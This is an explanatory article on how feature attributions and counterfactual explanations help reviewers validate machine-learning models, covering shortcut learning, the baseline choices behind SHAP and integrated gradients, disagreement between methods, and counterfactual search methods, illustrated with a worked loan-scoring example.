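# Counterfactual explanations and feature attribution as aids to human validation of models

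## What a reviewer has to find out about a model

Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations describe how a machine-learning model's output depends on its input. A feature attribution gives each part of the input (a column in a table, a word, a region of an image) a score for how much it contributed to a particular output. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input, usually close to the original, for which the model gives a different output. Researchers developed both for models whose internal workings are too complicated to follow. Developers now often supply one or the other to the people who must approve, audit or supervise a model.

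Validation means using evidence beyond an overall accuracy score to decide whether a model behaves well enough, and for acceptable reasons, to go into use. A reviewer is a person who judges a model or one of its outputs, such as a bank's model validator, an outside auditor, or a radiologist considering a model's suggestion.

### Why test accuracy leaves the matter open

Developers normally test a model on held-out data, examples they set aside before training so that the model cannot have memorised the answers. A high score is real evidence that the model has learned something general. But the held-out examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples, so both share any peculiarities of that collection.

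A reviewer has to find out whether a model relies on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label (the recorded right answer) in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers in the images. Both the markers and the rate of pneumonia differed between hospitals, so the markers helped predict the diagnosis. Other networks appeared to detect cancer but relied on staining patterns specific to a laboratory or scanner. The same correlations are often present in the validation and test data, so accuracy stays high throughout development but can drop sharply when the model is used on images in which the marker has changed or disappeared.

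Suppose a developer tests two models on 1,000 held-out X-rays, and the marker agrees with the diagnosis in 950 of them. A model that responds only to the marker scores 95%, the same as a model that responds to the state of the lungs and gets 50 hard cases wrong. If a hospital that prints the same marker on every image then uses both models, the first will give every patient the same answer, while the second has no obvious reason to get worse.

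Average accuracy also doesn't show where the errors fall. The marker-only model is wrong on every one of the 50 patients whose marker and diagnosis disagree. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a model has high average accuracy but unacceptably low accuracy for particular subgroups. A reviewer who split the test set by marker would see the problem at once, but they would have to suspect the marker already and have enough patients whose marker and diagnosis disagree. Delzer and Bender found that such cases are often so scarce in validation data that choosing between models becomes unreliable.

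*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) puts the idea formally. Split the input into a core part and a spurious part, and let *y* be the target. In the training data the spurious part carries information about *y* that the core part lacks:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}}$$

Shortcut learning is reliance on the spurious part of the input, which helps predict the label in the training data but adds no information about it in deployment once the core part is known. Held-out data from the training collection contain the same spurious association, so a larger held-out set only gives a more precise estimate of performance under training conditions, not in deployment.

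*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) stresses, however, that a correlation in the data does not prove that the model uses it as a shortcut. In one case it reports, the internal features of UNI, a large model for tissue images, revealed which hospital a slide came from with an AUC of 0.948, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Zhang then filtered out most of the hospital information. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell to 0.579, but the AUC for identifying disease barely moved, from 0.982 to 0.961. The features had therefore contained information about the hospital that good disease prediction hardly needed. To show that a model relies on a cue, someone has to alter the cue, keep the clinical content fixed and see whether the output changes.

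No test can settle whether a model's reliance on a signal is improper. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested explanation methods by planting signals such as hospital tags in training images, and it leaves that judgement to domain expertise. A hospital tag on a hand X-ray plainly has no bearing on the patient's age. Demographic attributes are harder to judge because they can be both shortcuts and medically relevant. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists demographic imbalance as a source of shortcuts, along with scanner artefacts and hospital workflows, but a model that ignores a patient's age or sex may be worse as a result.

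### Three separate judgements

A reviewer may need to know whether a model relies on the wrong features, or what it will do on new inputs. The second matters to anyone who has to set limits on the model's use or plan around its behaviour. A clinician or loan officer reviewing a single case mostly needs to know whether the model's output for that case is right.

Understanding a model can mean several things, and *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives good reasons not to assume that progress on one is progress on the rest. It reviews 32 papers that measured how well people understand models when given explanations, and sorts the measures by what they tested. Let *f* be the function that gives the true answer for each input, and *g* the model. Some experiments test whether people can work out *f*, the right answer. Others test whether people grasp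 *g*, for instance by asking them to guess the model's output. The rest test whether people can spot model error, the inputs on which *f* and *g* disagree.

A reviewer needs to know only *g* to predict the model's output, but also needs to know *f* to judge whether that output is right. Recognizing that a model relies on the wrong features requires both, because the features it uses depend on *g*, but the reviewer has to know the task to tell that they are wrong.

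Chen and colleagues' main theoretical result is that an explanation can improve someone's understanding of *g*, but not of the right answer or the model's errors unless they bring some knowledge of the task themselves. This is because explanation methods mostly compute their results from *g*. For example, a layperson looking at a chest X-ray with a saliency map, a feature attribution drawn over the image as a heat map, may learn that the model responded to the lower left lung. They still can't tell whether that area is diseased, whereas a radiologist can look at it and form a view.

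Task knowledge can affect a reviewer's judgment even when it is wrong. In experiments that controlled what participants could know about the task, Chen and colleagues found that people agreed with the model more often when they could not rely on their intuitions, and also when the explanation fitted their intuitions. The team notes that these experiments support the theory but do not directly prove it. Still, the second finding should worry a reviewer whose intuitions are wrong in the same places as the model.

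Experiments on apartment prices show that people can make one of these judgements well and another badly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the selling prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or saw it as a black box. The researchers chose the apartments and models so that nearly all the predictions were identical across conditions, so the conditions differed mainly in how the model was presented. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price.

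People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at guessing the model's predictions. On ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom and took no account of the mismatch. People who could see a formula corrected this error less than people who saw a black box. The result held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

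The people who saw the formula were probably too busy reading coefficients to notice the unusual numbers of bathrooms. When the researchers added a note pointing out the odd apartments in the last experiment, the difference between formula and black box almost disappeared. The participants were laypeople who saw a formula rather than an attribution or a counterfactual, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals using a different display. The result is still a reason not to use a test of prediction in place of a test of error detection.

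The other pairings fail for simpler reasons. A model that relies on a hospital marker is right about every patient whose marker agrees with the diagnosis, so proving that it uses a shortcut does not show that a particular output is wrong. A model with no shortcut still makes mistakes. A reviewer may also predict a model's outputs almost perfectly while wrongly believing that it responds to the lungs, if the marker matches the lungs in every X-ray in the exercise. Only an image in which the two conflict would reveal the misunderstanding.

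### What each kind of explanation answers

Reviewers are asked to use explanations because somebody has to answer for the model, and an accuracy figure gives that person little to check. Laws increasingly call for such a person, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able to understand a system's limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". The article does not require any particular explanation, and experiments on whether explanations help have given mixed and sometimes negative results. The article does not apply yet. An amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex,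 moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

A feature attribution shows how much each feature counted towards a model's output. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives an example for a borrower with an above-average estimated risk of default, in which the size of the loan accounts for roughly 2.5 percentage points of that risk. A reviewer can scan a list of attributions for features the model should not be using.

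A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a model's output to change. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. In their definition, some variables take new values, the others stay the same, and the model returns a different result. Ideally the change is as small as possible. One decision may have more than one counterfactual, and Wachter and colleagues think that giving several varied ones is often more useful than giving only the closest.

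Feature weights and counterfactual explanations answer different questions, and neither answer can be inferred from the other. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a refused credit application in which income and loan amount have the largest weights. Those weights don't show whether changing either feature would have been enough to reverse the refusal, whether both would have had to change, or whether the application would have been refused even then. The weights describe the model's score, but the decision depends on which side of a threshold the score falls, and a feature can change the score considerably without moving it across the threshold.

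Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, tested the features that two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, ranked highest on real income and credit datasets. Often, changing a top feature could not flip the model's output, and holding it fixed did not keep the output in place. On two of the datasets, they could produce more counterfactuals by changing features outside the top three than by changing any one of the top three. Which features looked important also depended on the method. For a model with over 200 features that predicted hospital admission, LIME ranked the patient's main complaint highest, SHAP ranked demographic features highest, and a counterfactual method called DiCE pointed to the triage data.

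A counterfactual describes only the model. It can show that the lender's model would approve an applicant with an income of £45,000, but not whether someone on that income is more likely to repay.

### A loan model

A model small enough to work through by hand makes these differences easier to see. It has three yes/no features, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the applicant has a steady job (J), whether the applicant has low debt (D), and whether the applicant lives in a postcode that the lender favours (P). The score is

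**20J + 20D + 30P + 10JD**

and the model approves any applicant who scores 60 or more. The last term adds 10 points only for someone who has both a steady job and low debt.

An applicant with a steady job and low debt who lives outside the favoured postcodes has J = 1, D = 1 and P = 0. The score is 20 + 20 + 0 + 10 = 50, and the model refuses the loan. A reviewer who has the formula can predict the model's decision on any applicant and can see that postcode carries the largest weight. Judging whether a lender may properly use postcode requires knowledge of lending and the law, and the reviewer cannot tell from the formula whether this applicant would have repaid.

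## Computing and reading feature attributions

A reviewer can read the loan model's formula, but a large neural network or an ensemble of a thousand decision trees has no such formula. Attribution methods instead run the model on altered inputs or calculate how sensitive its output is to each feature. Different methods can give very different scores for the same output, even when none contains a mistake. The example of the refused applicant, who has a steady job and low debt but the wrong postcode, illustrates why.

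### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains one output of any model by fitting a much simpler model to its behaviour near that input. It first breaks the input into units that a person can recognise, such as the words of a document or patches of similar pixels in an image. It makes many copies of the input with random units switched off (missing words, greyed-out patches) and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, using only a handful of units, and the coefficients are the attributions. The fit minimises

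$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where *f*(*z*) is the model's output on an altered copy *z*, *z′* records which units are on, *g* is the linear model, and π gives more weight to copies that are close to the original input *x*.

In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a classifier separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

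For the loan applicant, the units can be the three answers, with "off" meaning the opposite answer. A linear model fitted to all eight possible applicants with equal weights gives +25 for the steady job, +25 for low debt and −30 for the postcode. It scores this applicant at 47.5 instead of the true 50, because a linear model cannot represent the 10 points that depend on having both a steady job and low debt. If similar applicants get more weight, the first two attributions rise from 25 towards 30. The user chooses the size of the neighbourhood, and the attributions change with that choice.

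The choice of units also limits what LIME can reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph as retro, which switching patches on and off would not explain. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result, which is useful to request.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the players are features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for the input in question and its output for a baseline, a reference input chosen for comparison. The calculation starts from the baseline and switches the features to the input's values one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each step. Since a feature's effect can depend on which features have already changed, its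 attribution is the average over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the full set of features, and *S* is any subset of *F* that leaves out feature *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the features in *S* have the input's values and the others have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

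The baseline is an applicant whose three answers are all 0, with a score of 0. If the steady job (J) changes before the low debt (D), it adds 20 points. If it changes afterwards, it adds 30, because it also brings in the 10-point bonus. Each happens in three of the six possible orders, so J gets the average of 25, and D gets 25 by the same reasoning. The postcode (P) is 0 for both the baseline and the applicant, so it adds nothing in any order and gets 0.

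If the baseline is now an applicant whose answers are all 1, with a score of 80, the job and debt already match those of the applicant being explained. Changing the postcode from 1 to 0 removes 30 points, whatever order the features are changed in.

| Baseline | Baseline score | J | D | P | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | +25 | +25 | 0 | 50 |
| All ones | 80 | 0 | 0 | −30 | 50 |

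Both rows are correct, but they compare the applicant with different people. The first row explains the 50-point gap between this applicant and someone with nothing in their favour, and it makes the refusal look unconnected with the postcode. The second explains the 30-point gap between this applicant and someone with every advantage, and it makes the refusal look wholly due to the postcode. The model approves only applicants with every advantage, so someone who wants to know why it refused the loan needs the second row.

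Changing the baseline changes the question, as Sarpong and Commey argue in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), so a different answer is a fault only if the analyst hides the baseline or presents one answer as the true one. But a single baseline can mislead a reviewer, because any feature whose value matches the baseline's gets zero, however heavily the model relies on it. When the postcodes match, a zero for postcode is therefore no evidence that the model ignores it. Before drawing that conclusion, the reviewer should repeat the calculation with a baseline that has a different postcode.

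Many tools use a set of background data instead of one baseline and average the results. If half the background applicants are all zeros and half are all ones, the loan applicant's attributions are +12.5, +12.5 and −15, which add up to the 10 points between the average score of 40 and the applicant's 50. The postcode's attribution depends on who is in the background data. If only a tenth of the background applicants lived in favoured postcodes, it would shrink to −3, even though the model would be the same.

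Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive feature attributions that meet three requirements: the attributions account for the whole output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much with every combination of other features. This is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to an improvised score, but someone must still choose the baseline, because the proof assumes a definition of what it means for a feature to be missing.

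Calculating Shapley values exactly requires covering every subset of the features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values with a regression like LIME's, but with weights chosen to produce Shapley values. A variant, TreeSHAP, calculates them exactly and quickly for ensembles of decision trees.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A reviewer with access to the inside of a neural network can use the gradient, which takes less computation and needs no baseline. The gradient measures how quickly the output changes when one feature changes slightly. If the loan applicant's yes/no answers are treated as numbers that can vary, the gradient is 30 for each of the job, the debt and the postcode, so it gives the postcode as much weight as the other two.

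The gradient's weakness is that it describes the model only near the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though *x* is the only reason the output is 1.

Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline *x′* to the input *x*:

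$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As α runs from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to its real value. The attributions then add up to the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)=F(x)-F(x')$$

This property is called completeness, and Shapley values have it too. In the flat-function example, integrated gradients give *x* its full credit of 1. On the loan model, they reproduce both rows of the table, so they have the same problem with baselines.

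Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The first number is always the smaller on the straight line between them, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. Shapley values give each number half, since the output stays at 0 until both have changed. The team calls preferring either result "somewhat subjective". But integrated gradients need much less computation for images, at 20 to 300 gradient calculations per image.

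For image models, they propose an all-black image as the baseline. The first factor in the formula is then zero for every black pixel, so if a model relied on a dark patch of an X-ray, the attribution map would show nothing there. Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image.

### Saliency maps for images

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of one class's score with respect to each pixel. These maps tend to look like static, because the gradients of a deep network can vary sharply between almost identical images. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients. Adding more noise makes the map steadier, but the map then describes a wider neighbourhood of images around the one under review.

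Grad-CAM works with larger regions. A convolutional network, a common design for image models, ends its image-processing stage with a stack of small grids, each recording where in the image some learned pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first calculate how sensitive the score for a class *c* is to each cell of a grid, then average over the cells to get one weight per grid. The map is the weighted sum of the grids, with negative values set to zero:

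$$L^{c}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^{c}A^{k}\Bigr)$$

Here *A* with index *k* is the *k*th grid, α is its weight for class *c*, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat when the user asks about "cat" and the dog when the user asks about "dog". Selvaraju and colleagues found that the finer-grained gradient methods produced nearly identical pictures for both. Grad-CAM's map is coarser, however. In the networks they used, it was a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretches to cover the whole image. A small hospital tag next to a shoulder may therefore appear as a warm area over both. Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, which removes any region that counted against the class, and a clinician may care about those regions as much as the ones that counted for it.

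### Attributions for text

The same methods work on text once the analyst has chosen the units. LIME can delete words, and integrated gradients can start from a baseline that replaces the numbers representing each word with zeros. But words act in combination, which makes attributions to single words harder to interpret. Suppose a model scores "good" at +1, "not good" at −1, and both "not" and an empty review at 0. The Shapley value of "not" is −1, the average of 0 and −2. The value of "good" is 0, the average of +1 and −1, so a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the model ignores "good".

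Scoring whole sentences keeps such phrases together. For language models that answer questions about a passage, one approach removes or alters parts of the passage and measures how the answer changes. Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that sentence-level attributions helped an AI judge predict a model's other answers, while word-level attributions hardly helped. But a sentence score doesn't show which part of the sentence mattered, so a reviewer looking for a suspicious name or phrase still needs scores for individual words.

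### Questions to ask about an attribution

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. It covers technical matters such as the number of samples and the random seeds, but a few of the choices can reverse a reviewer's conclusion. The baseline is one such choice, and the software's default may not suit the question.

An attribution also depends on which output it explains. An image model has a score for every class, and the evidence for pneumonia is not just the reverse of the evidence for a healthy lung. Attributing a decision can also give different results from attributing a score. With the all-zeros baseline, attributing the loan model's decision instead of its score gives all three features zero, because the decision is refusal for both the applicant and the baseline, so there is no difference to divide among them.

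How important a feature looks depends on how the data is divided into columns. If the lender stored the postcode as two columns, and the model used the average of the two, each would get −15 instead of the single column's −30. A signal spread over 20 columns could drop off a list of the top ten features, so a reviewer should ask for the attributions of related columns to be added together.

Correlated features are harder because there are two defensible ways to treat a missing feature. Suppose the loan data also include the branch where the customer applied, which always matches the postcode, and the model doesn't use it. One method fills in missing features from background data as if all features were independent. It gives the branch zero credit, which correctly describes what the model uses, but it tests the model on impossible applicants whose branch and postcode conflict. A model may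 behave strangely on inputs unlike its training data. The other method fills in missing features with values that fit the known ones. This avoids impossible applicants, but the branch gets half of the postcode's credit because knowing the branch reveals the postcode.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the second way, then assumed independence to make it practical to compute. Sarpong and Commey recommend the first way as the default for tabular data, with the second as a supplement when the correlation is meaningful. A reviewer who wants to know which columns the model uses should follow that advice. A reviewer looking for proxies for a protected characteristic may want both.

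The last choice is whether to look at one case or many. Developers often combine attributions from many cases to rank features for the whole model, but positive and negative values can cancel out. With the half-and-half background data, postcode gets +15 for every applicant in a favoured postcode and −15 for everyone else. If the two groups are the same size, the average is zero. Averaging the absolute values gives 15 but loses the direction of the effect.

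Overall rankings also change when a developer retrains a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and proved that the problem is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. For example, income and the ratio of debt to income carry much of the same information, so one model can rely mainly on income while an equally accurate model relies mainly on the ratio. A ranking that puts the two features in the same order for both models must be wrong about one of the models.

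Caraker and colleagues propose training 25 or more models, averaging their SHAP values, and reporting a tie where the order of the features isn't stable. This is a good check on a claim like "income is the main driver of risk". It is less useful to someone approving one particular model, which may rely on income more than on the debt ratio even where the averages show a tie. That person needs the attributions of the model going into use, and a new set each time the developer retrains it.

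### What an attribution cannot reveal about nearby inputs

A positive attribution for income does not reliably show that more income would raise the score. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that such conclusions can be no better than random guesses for any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of simpler parts, the model's attributions are the sums of the parts' attributions.

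Two models can give a feature the same attribution but respond differently when its value changes. For example, two lenders' models might both give 30 points to a baseline applicant who earns £20,000 and 50 points to an otherwise identical applicant who earns £40,000. In the first model, the score rises by one point for every extra £1,000. In the second, it climbs to 60 at £30,000 and then falls by one point per £1,000. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be +20 in both models, but a £5,000 rise would take the applicant earning £40,000 to 55 points in the first model and 45 in the second.

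The theorem generalises this. Suppose a reviewer uses some rule to decide, from the attributions alone, whether a model responds in a certain way when a feature changes within a given range. In the worst case, the reviewer is at least as likely to conclude that the model responds this way when it does not as when it does. The result holds if the class of models is flexible enough to bend between the baseline and the range, as neural networks easily are, and if the baseline data do not all lie inside the range. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested SHAP and integrated gradients on eight datasets and got results close to random guessing, which suggests that the problem is not limited to the worst case.

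The theorem has sometimes been overstated. Caraker and colleagues, for instance, say it proves that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but two of the most popular methods have both properties. The theorem also does not rule out every inference from attributions. For a model known to be linear, the attribution divided by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the exact effect of any change. For very small changes, the plain gradient gives the effect. LIME and plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them, but that is not evidence that they do better for larger changes.

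Most importantly, a reviewer can change the income and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues found that when the question is specific, this simple method of repeated runs can do better than elaborate attribution methods. Running the model once with the loan applicant's postcode changed would settle what the two rows of the table left in doubt.

### When methods disagree

Reviewers who use more than one method will often get conflicting answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with these tools. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had run into disagreements. They rarely compared the raw numbers, which they knew were on different scales. They were bothered when two explanations had different top features, ranked features in a different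 order, or showed the same feature counting for the outcome in one and against it in the other.

The team then compared six methods on four datasets. On a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two groups disagreed. This may be because methods in the second group multiply gradients by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline, which in the loan model can turn a gradient of 30 for postcode into an attribution of 0.

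Agreement was worse for text. For most pairs of methods applied to a news classifier, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank in both. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

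Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Of the 14 who met such conflicts in their own work, seven had a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more accurate. The sample is small, but choosing by intuition is a particular worry in validation because a reviewer who does so will tend to reject the explanation that reveals an unexpected flaw.

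Sarpong and Commey offer a better procedure. The first step is to check that both methods explain the same output in the same units. The next is to compare their baselines and their treatment of missing features, and to rerun each method with more samples to see how much of the gap is noise. Only the gap that remains is a real disagreement. Deciding between the methods then requires a test of faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the output depends on. Many conflicts should disappear before that point, since the methods were measuring different things.

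*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025) introduce another method in *CID*. They generate altered inputs, some that change a model's output and some that do not, then rank features by how differently each is distributed in the two groups. They note that there is no accepted ground truth for judging any of these rankings.

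Agreement between attribution methods is weaker evidence than it looks. SHAP and integrated gradients agree perfectly about the loan applicant when both use the all-zeros baseline, including an attribution of zero for the postcode.

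## Generating and reading counterfactual explanations

The loan model has only eight possible applicants, so a reviewer can score them all:

| | Neither | Steady job only | Low debt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other postcode | 0 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Favoured postcode | 30 | 50 | 50 | 80 |

The refused applicant, who has everything except a favoured postcode, scores 50, and approval requires 60. Losing the job or the low debt would lower the score to 20, while a favoured postcode would raise it to 80. Changing the postcode alone is the only way to reverse the refusal, because 80 is the only score above 60 in the table.

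With the all-zeros baseline, the attribution for the postcode was zero because the applicant and the baseline have the same postcode. The counterfactual compares the applicant with the nearest applicant the model approves, who differs only in postcode. An analyst using counterfactuals doesn't have to choose a baseline but does have to define "nearest", and many of the problems with counterfactuals come from that definition.

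### The original search

Most models have far too many possible inputs to list, so an algorithm has to search for the change. Wachter and colleagues set up the search as a minimisation:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here *x* is the original input, *x′* is the candidate counterfactual, *f* is the model and *y′* is the output the user wants. The squared term measures how far the candidate's output is from *y′*, and *d* measures how far the candidate has moved from the original. The number λ sets the balance between them. In practice the algorithm finds the best *x′* for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to the target. The optimisation software that trains a neural network by adjusting its weights on fixed data can also run this search, by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input.

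For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much feature *k* usually varies in the data. Dividing by it puts income and age on a comparable scale. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squared ones, tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to read.

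An example with law students shows how much the choice of distance matters. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the search proposed a grade-point average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4, and an exam score of 20.6. The squared differences for that proposal add up to about 38, compared with about 276 for raising the exam score alone to 34.9, so the impossible proposal counted as much closer to the original student. With the weighted distance, the search left the grade-point average alone and proposed the exam score of 34.9. The search also returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for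 race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1, until the team restricted it to those two values.

### Several answers, few changes and realistic inputs

Wachter and colleagues could get more than one counterfactual by restarting the search from random points, but different starts often lead to the same answer. DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, searches for a set of *k* counterfactuals together and rewards differences between them. It minimises

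$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\mathrm{yloss}\bigl(f(c_i),y\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i}\mathrm{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(K),\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{dist}(c_i,c_j)}$$

The first two terms serve the same purposes as in the original loss. However, yloss stops penalising a counterfactual once its output is safely past the decision threshold, because pushing the output to 1 would require needlessly large changes. The determinant of *K* measures how varied the counterfactuals are. For two counterfactuals it equals 1 − 1/(1 + dist)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if one unit apart, and close to 1 if far apart.

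After its search, DiCE reduces the number of changed features. It restores the original values of numerical features that changed only slightly, one at a time, for as long as the model's decision stays reversed. Users can also hold certain features constant or limit their range.

In tests on four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid (they changed the output) and distinct, even when the team asked for ten. On data about criminal defendants, most of the ten from the next best method were duplicates or invalid. But DiCE's more varied sets were also further from the original input. Mothilal and colleagues also trained a very simple classifier on each set, as a stand-in for a person guessing how the model treats similar inputs. Its guesses improved quickly as the number of counterfactuals grew, and two seemed to be enough. On most of the datasets, though, DiCE's sets gave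 it little advantage over sets generated without a reward for variety. The argument for variety is therefore that it reveals more of the features a decision depends on, since this test doesn't show that it helps anyone predict the model.

Counterfactuals can be close to the original input and varied but still unrealistic. Over a third of the census-data counterfactuals that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without increasing the person's age. Mothilal and colleagues remove such cases afterwards, using user-supplied rules about which features must change together.

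Realistic counterfactuals are harder to generate for images, because nobody can write down rules for what makes pixels look like a photograph. A search for the smallest change often finds an adversarial example, an image whose label changes even though people can't see the alteration. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) describes several remedies. One is to return a real example from the dataset that has a different output. This guarantees realism, but the example may be quite unlike the original if the dataset has no close match. Another is to add a term to the loss that penalises inputs unlike the training data. A third is to search among images that a generative model can produce, which researchers have also done for expert audits.

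An advisor should always discard an impossible counterfactual, but a reviewer sometimes needs one. Suppose again that every applicant's branch matches their postcode. Changing only the postcode creates an impossible applicant, but it directly tests which of the two columns the model uses. Changing both keeps the applicant realistic but doesn't show which column the model uses. Wachter and colleagues defend changing features independently for a related purpose, helping people check their own records for mistakes. A clerk can easily enter one field wrongly and all the related fields correctly.

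### Edited text

Text has no obvious equivalent of a numerical change such as raising an income by £1,000. An early method by Martens and Provost, which Wachter and colleagues describe, deleted words from web pages until a classifier stopped labelling them "adult", but it could not add words. A newer method, CFNOW, converts a text into something like a row in a table. According to the review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), it first finds any change that alters the classification and then brings the changed text closer to the original.

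Deleting words often leaves broken sentences, and the model's output may change because of the broken grammar. A language model can write a fluent edit instead, but it may change the passage's tone or length as well as the target word, so a reviewer should compare the two versions in full. Researchers also alter prompts to test explanations of language models.

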